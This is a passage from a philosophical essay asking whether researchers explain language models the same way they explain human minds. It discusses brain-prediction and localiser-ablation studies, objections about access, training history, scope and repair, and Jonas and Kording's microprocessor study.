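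Suzuki and Sugawara nonetheless conclude that current language models fall short. The models underestimate how much people slow down when a sentence misleads them about its structure, and they learn from far more words than a child hears. Neuroscientists broadly agree on the order of processing stages in vision, so they can check whether a network's layers match it. They have no agreed order for language, and so no standard for a successful match. In the meantime, a model can show how language *could* arise without showing how it does in people. If a network learns a grammatical pattern without an innate rule for it, that weakens the claim that learners need such a rule.

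### Interventions on people and on models

*Making sense of transformer success* suggests that intervention could provide better evidence than correlation, but gives no examples of interventions in comparisons between language models and brains. At least two such studies had appeared before the paper came out in April 2025, and a paper it cites, by Antonello and colleagues, mentions one of them.

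In that 2024 study, Greta Tuckute and colleagues recorded the brain activity of five people as they read 1,000 varied sentences, and used GPT-2 XL to predict how strongly the language network would respond to each. The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond much more to language than to music or arithmetic. The researchers then searched a large collection of text for sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses. When new participants read the chosen sentences, their language networks responded as predicted.

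This is a harder test than an ordinary brain score, because the model had to identify extreme cases in advance and for different people. It also rules out that the regression had merely learned quirks of one set of scans. But the intervention was on what people read, so it shows that the model can help control a brain's response and leaves open whether any part of the model works like a part of the brain. The strength of the responses depended heavily on how surprising and well formed a sentence was, and two quite different systems could both respond to those properties.

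The other study intervened on the models. Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a "localiser" task, in which they compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave this task to language models:

1. Run the model on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 items long.
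2. Record every number in the residual stream after each layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, which makes 131,072 "units".
3. Rank the units by how reliably they respond more to the sentences.
4. Set the top 1 per cent to zero and test the model. For comparison, do the same with randomly chosen units.

Five models given "The quick brown fox" wrote gibberish when their language units were removed, but still continued with some version of "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead. Across ten models, removing even the top 0.125 per cent clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing as many random units made little difference. Like the human language network, the language units responded more to real sentences than to scrambled words or sentences full of invented words, and less to equations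 and computer code.

People with damage to the language network can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason, and understand what others believe. This is a large part of the evidence that the network is specialised for language. In an article by Peterse (2025), Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, compared the ablated models to stroke patients, but acknowledged that the team had not tested whether the models' other abilities survived. Testing this would be difficult, because a model's reasoning is hard to assess when its output is gibberish.

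*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues this point further. Setting a unit to zero can cause damage unrelated to the unit's normal role, and the localiser may have picked out a few outlier units whose loss would disrupt almost any task. The random sets would rarely include such units, so they are a weak control. In later, more specific work on grammar, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues identified the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that these units do support the models' performance.

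The method has worked less well beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localisers for theory of mind, which found specialised units in only four of the ten models, and for demanding tasks in general, which found them in only three. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) added a better control, the units that respond least to the task, and found that removing these sometimes did more damage than removing the supposedly specialised ones. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 20 models. Removing units found with theory-of-mind localisers generally also impaired the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, which suggests that the two abilities share some parts.

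### How far simulation carries over

Most of this work differs in form from Newell and Simon's simulations. Their program and RoboLobster each implement a mechanism that the target might share, whereas a brain score measures how well one system's activity predicts another's. The localiser studies more closely resemble explanations of people, because they assign a function to a set of parts, as neurologists do after a stroke. But they don't explain how those parts carry out the function.

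The methods overlap more here than in the other cases. Researchers use the same sentences and made-up words to locate language areas in people and language units in models, and they use the same regression to relate a person's brain to a model or to other brains. They have intervened by choosing what people read and by removing parts of models, but nobody has changed matching parts of a person's language network and a language model to see whether the effects agree.

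The noise ceiling gives language models and brains a common standard for prediction, since it compares a model's predictions of a person's brain activity with predictions made from other people's brain activity. Researchers agree less on what would count as an explanation. Kaplan and Craver's requirement applies to any model of a mechanism, but it is hard to apply to language when so little is known about the stages by which the brain processes a sentence. Critics of the ablation studies also want evidence that the units are sufficient for language as well as necessary, and neuroscientists cannot isolate a person's language network to test whether it is sufficient.

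The difference in aim matters most for the fifth step of the argument. In nearly all the studies of brain scores, researchers use a model to learn about the brain, or to reconstruct from a scan what someone is hearing. This work is part of cognitive science, and it aims to explain the person. Only the localiser studies, which borrow a method from neuroscience to find out how a language model is organised, support the claim that researchers explain language models in the same way as human minds.

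## Reasons to think the difference is one of kind

Across the seven cases, how closely explanations of people and models match depends mostly on which respect one compares.

| Case | Form | Method | Standard | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity tracking | Same | Same stories, but only models allow exact swaps | Stricter for models | Different |
| Theory of mind | Same for functional analyses | Same tests, unlike interventions | Looser for models' tests, stricter for their mechanisms | Mostly different |
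| Errors and inferences | Same | Same, but researchers can retrain only models | Varies within both fields | Partly shared |
| Induction heads | Same | Mostly the same | Much the same | Different |
| Mental arithmetic | Same | Partly shared | Different, neither simply stricter | Different |
| Verbal reports | Partly the same | Same | Closer checks on models, better theory for people | Very different |
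| Predicting brain activity | Mostly different | Most alike | Same for prediction, unsettled for explanation | Mostly to explain the brain |

The explanations have the same form in the first five cases, and their methods overlap to some extent in all seven. Their aims match least. A critic can accept all this and still hold that the two sorts of explanation differ in kind, for reasons that apply to every case.

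Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that what counts as a good explanation depends on the phenomenon, not on the object that displays it. This gives a reason to expect the same kind of explanation for people and models when they display the same phenomenon. For example, when sorting pictures into categories, people rely mainly on shape and some image networks rely mainly on texture. The two explanations differ in content, but both break the decision down into the detection of simpler features. The argument assumes that people and models do display the same phenomenon, which is doubtful wherever a test may not measure the same trait in both.

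An argument for a difference in kind has to show more than a difference in content or in how well researchers know the two systems. One way to check is to suppose that researchers had all the evidence they wanted about both. If the two explanations would then be of the same sort, the argument establishes only a difference in evidence.

### Complete access

Researchers can record every number inside a language model, copy the model, and rerun it from the same state with one value changed, which they cannot do with a brain. This lets them make the kind of isolated change that Woodward's account of causes requires and see the result for one prompt. Psychologists usually have to compare groups of people or average over many trials. One could therefore argue that the difference goes beyond the amount of data, because psychologists explain a statistical tendency, whereas an attribution graph explains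 a single answer.

But psychologists mostly use averages to test claims about what happens inside a person. When Siegler found that the counting equation hid several strategies, he took this as a reason to look at single trials.

Access also comes in degrees. Biologists can destroy single neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and watch its behaviour change, and neuroscientists can switch groups of neurons on and off in mice. If access determined the kind of explanation, worms and people would need different kinds. Access varies between researchers too. Kosinski could only send prompts to GPT-4, while its developers could inspect its activations, and it would be odd if they needed different kinds of explanation for the same answers.

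Access to a model's internals gives researchers much better evidence, but it does not explain anything by itself, because they still have to decide what the evidence shows. Thompson points out that a network is completely transparent in one sense, because we know all its parameters and the exact function it computes. People who still call it a black box must want to know something else. Trott, in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, makes a similar point about language models, whose weights we know exactly although we learn little from a matrix of numbers. Even in networks small enough to search exhaustively, several circuits and algorithms can fit the evidence equally well. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about models' internals undermine the idea that models merely imitate text, but only when combined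 with a theory of what understanding is.

### A training run and a childhood

A language model's architecture and objective are known, and at least its developers have a record of its training. But it has no evolutionary history, body or childhood, which are what people cite to explain where a human ability came from. So perhaps a model's abilities cannot be explained in that way.

Thompson uses a distinction from philosophy between constitutive and etiological explanations. A constitutive explanation describes a system's parts and how they produce a phenomenon, while an etiological explanation describes what led up to it. In Wesley Salmon's example, explaining the destruction of Hiroshima requires both an account of nuclear chain reactions and an account of how an aeroplane carried the bomb there. In 2021 Thompson thought neuroscience and machine learning mostly asked different questions.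 Neuroscientists often looked for constitutive explanations, even of learning, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly explained a network's behaviour by how the network had learned it.

That division has not lasted. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) objects that most mechanistic interpretability research now studies finished models and neglects how their circuits developed. It argues that a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behaviour, not only why it gave a particular output.

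*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to in-context learning and to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The taxonomy covers both how a system works and how it came to work that way. An account of how adults understand a sentence differs in temporal scope from one of how children learn grammar, just as an account of a finished induction head differs from one of how it forms. None of the axes concerns whether a system grew up or was trained. This is only weak evidence for continuity between minds and models, because the taxonomy draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience and would naturally suit both.

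Actual studies of training are better evidence. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, compares them with developmental psychology, which charts the milestones of language learning in infants. Tyler Chang and colleagues compared small transformers, at many points in their training, with n-gram models. These predict a word from how often it has followed the previous n − 1 words. For n = 2:

P(iguana | that) = count("that iguana") / count("that")

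At around training step 1,000, the transformers' predictions first resembled those of a model based only on how common each word is. They then came closest to n-gram models with n = 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. Children also progress from single words to pairs, but the likeness is probably superficial, since children start with words like "mama" and "ball" rather than the most common ones, such as "the".

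A record of development can also support a claim about a mechanism. Trott and Pamela Rivière looked for attention heads that attend from an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to a word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". In the smallest model, some heads began to do this at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. Removing these heads made the model worse at telling the meanings apart, but only after it had learned to do so. The effect was smaller in larger models because several heads had similar functions.

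Sometimes only a network's training history explains what researchers find in it. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single category of object, which made them look promising for explaining how the networks work. As Biderman and colleagues recount, later studies found that these neurons made the networks perform worse and were left over from early training. Biologists similarly explain the hip bones of whales by their evolutionary history.

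Experimenters can also intervene on development in both fields. Angelica Chen and colleagues changed when syntactic structure formed inside a language model, and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye closed in newborn kittens for weeks or months, and found that few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye afterwards. Researchers may not do this to children, but that again limits the evidence they can gather.

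Evolution and the body explain some human abilities directly, whereas they affect a language model only through the people who built it and wrote its training text. No amount of evidence would remove this difference. But it is a difference in the content of the explanations, since both trace a present ability to the process that shaped it.

### One model or a population

Psychologists usually want their findings to hold for people in general. The best-known attribution graphs describe a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has since replaced. One might conclude that interpretability researchers, unlike psychologists, describe particular artefacts, as a historian describes a particular battle.

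Biderman and colleagues point out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of GPT-2 Small trained from different random weights (a different "seed"). In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across model sizes and stages of training. They found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the components that took part varied considerably. A claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects might therefore be true of only one training run.

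One remedy is to study models as a population. Trott discusses the Pythia models, each of which has several training runs, or seeds, that use the same text in the same order but start from different weights. The seeds' predictions converge early in training and then diverge. In the larger models they slowly converge again, so the seeds of a large model end up more alike than those of a small one. Researchers who average over seeds have chosen to treat the differences between them as noise. Psychologists make a similar choice when they decide whether to average over people or study how they differ.

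Thompson proposes that every why-question has a scope. We can ask why one network behaves as it does, why all networks of its design do, or why networks and brains both do. On this view, the difference raised in the objection is only one of scope. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, however, hold that general questions can require a different kind of explanation. For example, neurons with very different molecular parts can respond to electric current in the same way. We can explain this without describing any neuron's parts, by showing mathematically that the neurons all reduce to one simple model.

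Psychologists and interpretability researchers both ask general and particular questions. There might be a difference in kind if psychologists asked only general questions and interpretability researchers only particular ones. But neuropsychologists have learned about arithmetic from single patients, and Newell and Simon wrote a program to reproduce one student's steps. Olsson and colleagues followed dozens of models through training to find out when induction heads form.

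It is harder to decide which population a model belongs to than it is for a person. People belong to one species and share much of their development, so psychologists have some reason to extend a finding from one group to another, though they have often generalized too freely from students at Western universities. It is much less clear how far a finding about Pythia extends to Claude. Biderman and colleagues add that researchers often make claims about language models in general based on studies of models trained on text that is at least 90 per cent English. Ku and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity, because cognitive science has so far had few kinds of mind to study.

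The consistency that Tigges and colleagues found suggests that models, at least those of similar design, do not each work in their own way. If they did, there would be nothing general to explain, and this objection would succeed.

### Explaining in order to repair

Researchers often explain models in order to control them, and this could change what counts as a successful explanation. If they only want to fix a model, an explanation might be good enough whenever the fix works, even if the explanation is false.

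Biderman and colleagues describe a repair of this sort. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. Biderman and colleagues think anxieties about advanced AI and the needs of companies have pushed mainstream interpretability towards "compliance-style accounts" of single outputs.

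Some explanations for users do not try to describe the model. Grimsley's *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a pair of networks built by Brent Harrison and colleagues. One plays the video game Frogger, and the other gives reasons for the first one's moves. The second network learned from remarks human players made about their own moves, so it produces what a person might have said in the same situation. Harrison and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy in return for quick explanations that sound human. Grimsley replies that these "rationalizations" are not explanations.

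This does seem to be a difference in kind, since no further evidence about the first network would turn a reassuring story into a causal explanation. But the difference is between justifying and explaining, and people do both. Thompson notes that a system that recommends a criminal sentence may have to justify it by the norms a judge would follow, which need not involve describing how the system reached its decision. A judge's written reasons need not describe the judge's thinking either.

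Repairing a model often requires a true explanation, as when Tang and colleagues corrected many of a model's errors by erasing the mark that caused them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability requires an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to real causes and mechanisms in it, and to be open to refutation. The definition leaves out the researcher's aims, so under it those aims can affect which questions to ask and when to stop, but not whether an answer is true.

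### Whether networks have mechanisms to find

One can accept all these objections and still explain a network by its mechanisms. Strict mechanists doubt that a network can be explained this way, because its description leaves out its physical parts. Rabiza treats a network as a mechanism sketch and also compares it with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Gualtiero Piccinini counts a Turing machine as a mechanism even when nobody has built it, because the organised activities of its tape and reading device explain what it computes.

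The comparison seems fair, although neuroscientists cannot safely ignore the chemistry of a synapse the way interpretability researchers ignore the hardware a model runs on. But psychologists also leave out physical details, so this is more a difference between interpretability and neuroscience than between models and people.

Grimsley argues more broadly that existing accounts of explanation, causal or not, fail to fit deep networks. For example, the attention weights in a network that rates film reviews seemed to show which words mattered. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace altered the weights so that they highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the rating stayed the same. For Grimsley, the deeper problem is that a causal test requires a surgical intervention, which affects the outcome only through the one variable it changes. Grimsley argues that nobody can do this in a deep network,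 because each value depends on too many others to be changed separately. Some non-causal accounts have trouble too, because they use a model to explain something else, such as the weather, whereas a neural network is itself the model that needs explaining.

The claim about surgery seems mistaken, because activation patching can change a single activation. Later values change too, but only as effects of the intervention, which the definition allows. Grimsley's paper cites nothing later than 2020, and most such experiments on language models came after that. A better objection is that a single activation may mean too little for a change in it to explain anything, but this applies equally to single neurons in a brain. And if the number of connections ruled out causal explanation, it would rule it out for brains too.

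Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that searching for detailed mechanisms is a poor way to study systems as complex as language models. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without leaving out the unusual cases, which matter most for safety.

They also list methods that looked promising but later proved disappointing. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a decision, but the maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found components that seemed to carry out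 a particular task, but these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

This record is a good reason to be cautious about any single circuit. The argument from compression is weaker, because researchers explain one capacity at a time, and nobody expects a theory of memory to summarise a whole brain. Researchers can also use a mechanism to predict unusual cases, as when Tang and colleagues correctly predicted that a model would lose track of a hat that nobody had moved. Williams and colleagues deny that interpretability is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the smallest parts are not the most important.

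Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, their argument does not separate models from minds. They point out that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron, and they recommend starting from patterns across many artificial neurons, as psychologists start from higher-level characteristics. Researchers would then explain models less as neuroscientists explain brains and more as psychologists explain people. (They make the same comparison with meteorology, so it may hold for any complicated system.)

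Rabiza concedes that large networks may be close to non-decomposable, meaning that each part's behaviour depends so heavily on the others that dividing the system into parts explains little. In that case, the overall pattern of connections might explain more than any list of components. The difference would be one of kind if brains could be decomposed and networks could not. Nothing so far suggests that they differ in this way, and Rabiza compares the small, local mechanisms that researchers can find in networks with those that neuroscientists find in brains.

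### Neuroscience on a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether methods developed for brains work on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I contained this chip, and the Atari games console contained a nearly identical one. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every one while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

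Engineers explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with circuits such as adders, keeping numbers in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead to this explanation.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Break one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting, and 186 stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game, because each belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder |
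| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Test whether past activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the method missed the connection back from the accumulator |
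| Reduce the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip but still could not understand it, which strengthens the reply to the argument from access. Their results also weaken some common inferences in both fields. If damage to a brain region abolishes one ability, that does not show that the region is specialised for it. Likewise, an attention head whose removal spoils one task could be doing something much more general, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" were.

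However, the failure was in the methods of discovery, not in the kind of explanation. The engineers' account of the chip is mechanistic, because it describes the chip's parts, their activities and their organisation.

Jonas and Kording suggest that they could have learned more from breaking transistors if they had also controlled which code the chip was running, so that it repeated a single computation. They also suggest that with a better theory they would have known to look for adders, and that they could have used methods that search for a hierarchy of parts or combine data from several processors. Interpretability researchers can already do much of this with interchange interventions, which test a proposed algorithm on controlled pairs of prompts. They can also build test cases whose workings they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns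 a simple program into the weights of a transformer.

The comparison between a chip and a language model is also limited, because Jonas and Kording broke the chip's hardware, not the program it was running. The program determines whether the chip plays Donkey Kong or Pitfall, while the same hardware runs both. Chris Olah, whom Rabiza quotes, compares a network's parameters to a program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. If the comparison is right, removing an attention head is more like deleting some lines of the game's code than breaking a transistor. In brains, the connections that store what someone has learned are also part of the machinery that uses it, so neuroscientists may not be able to study the program separately from the hardware.
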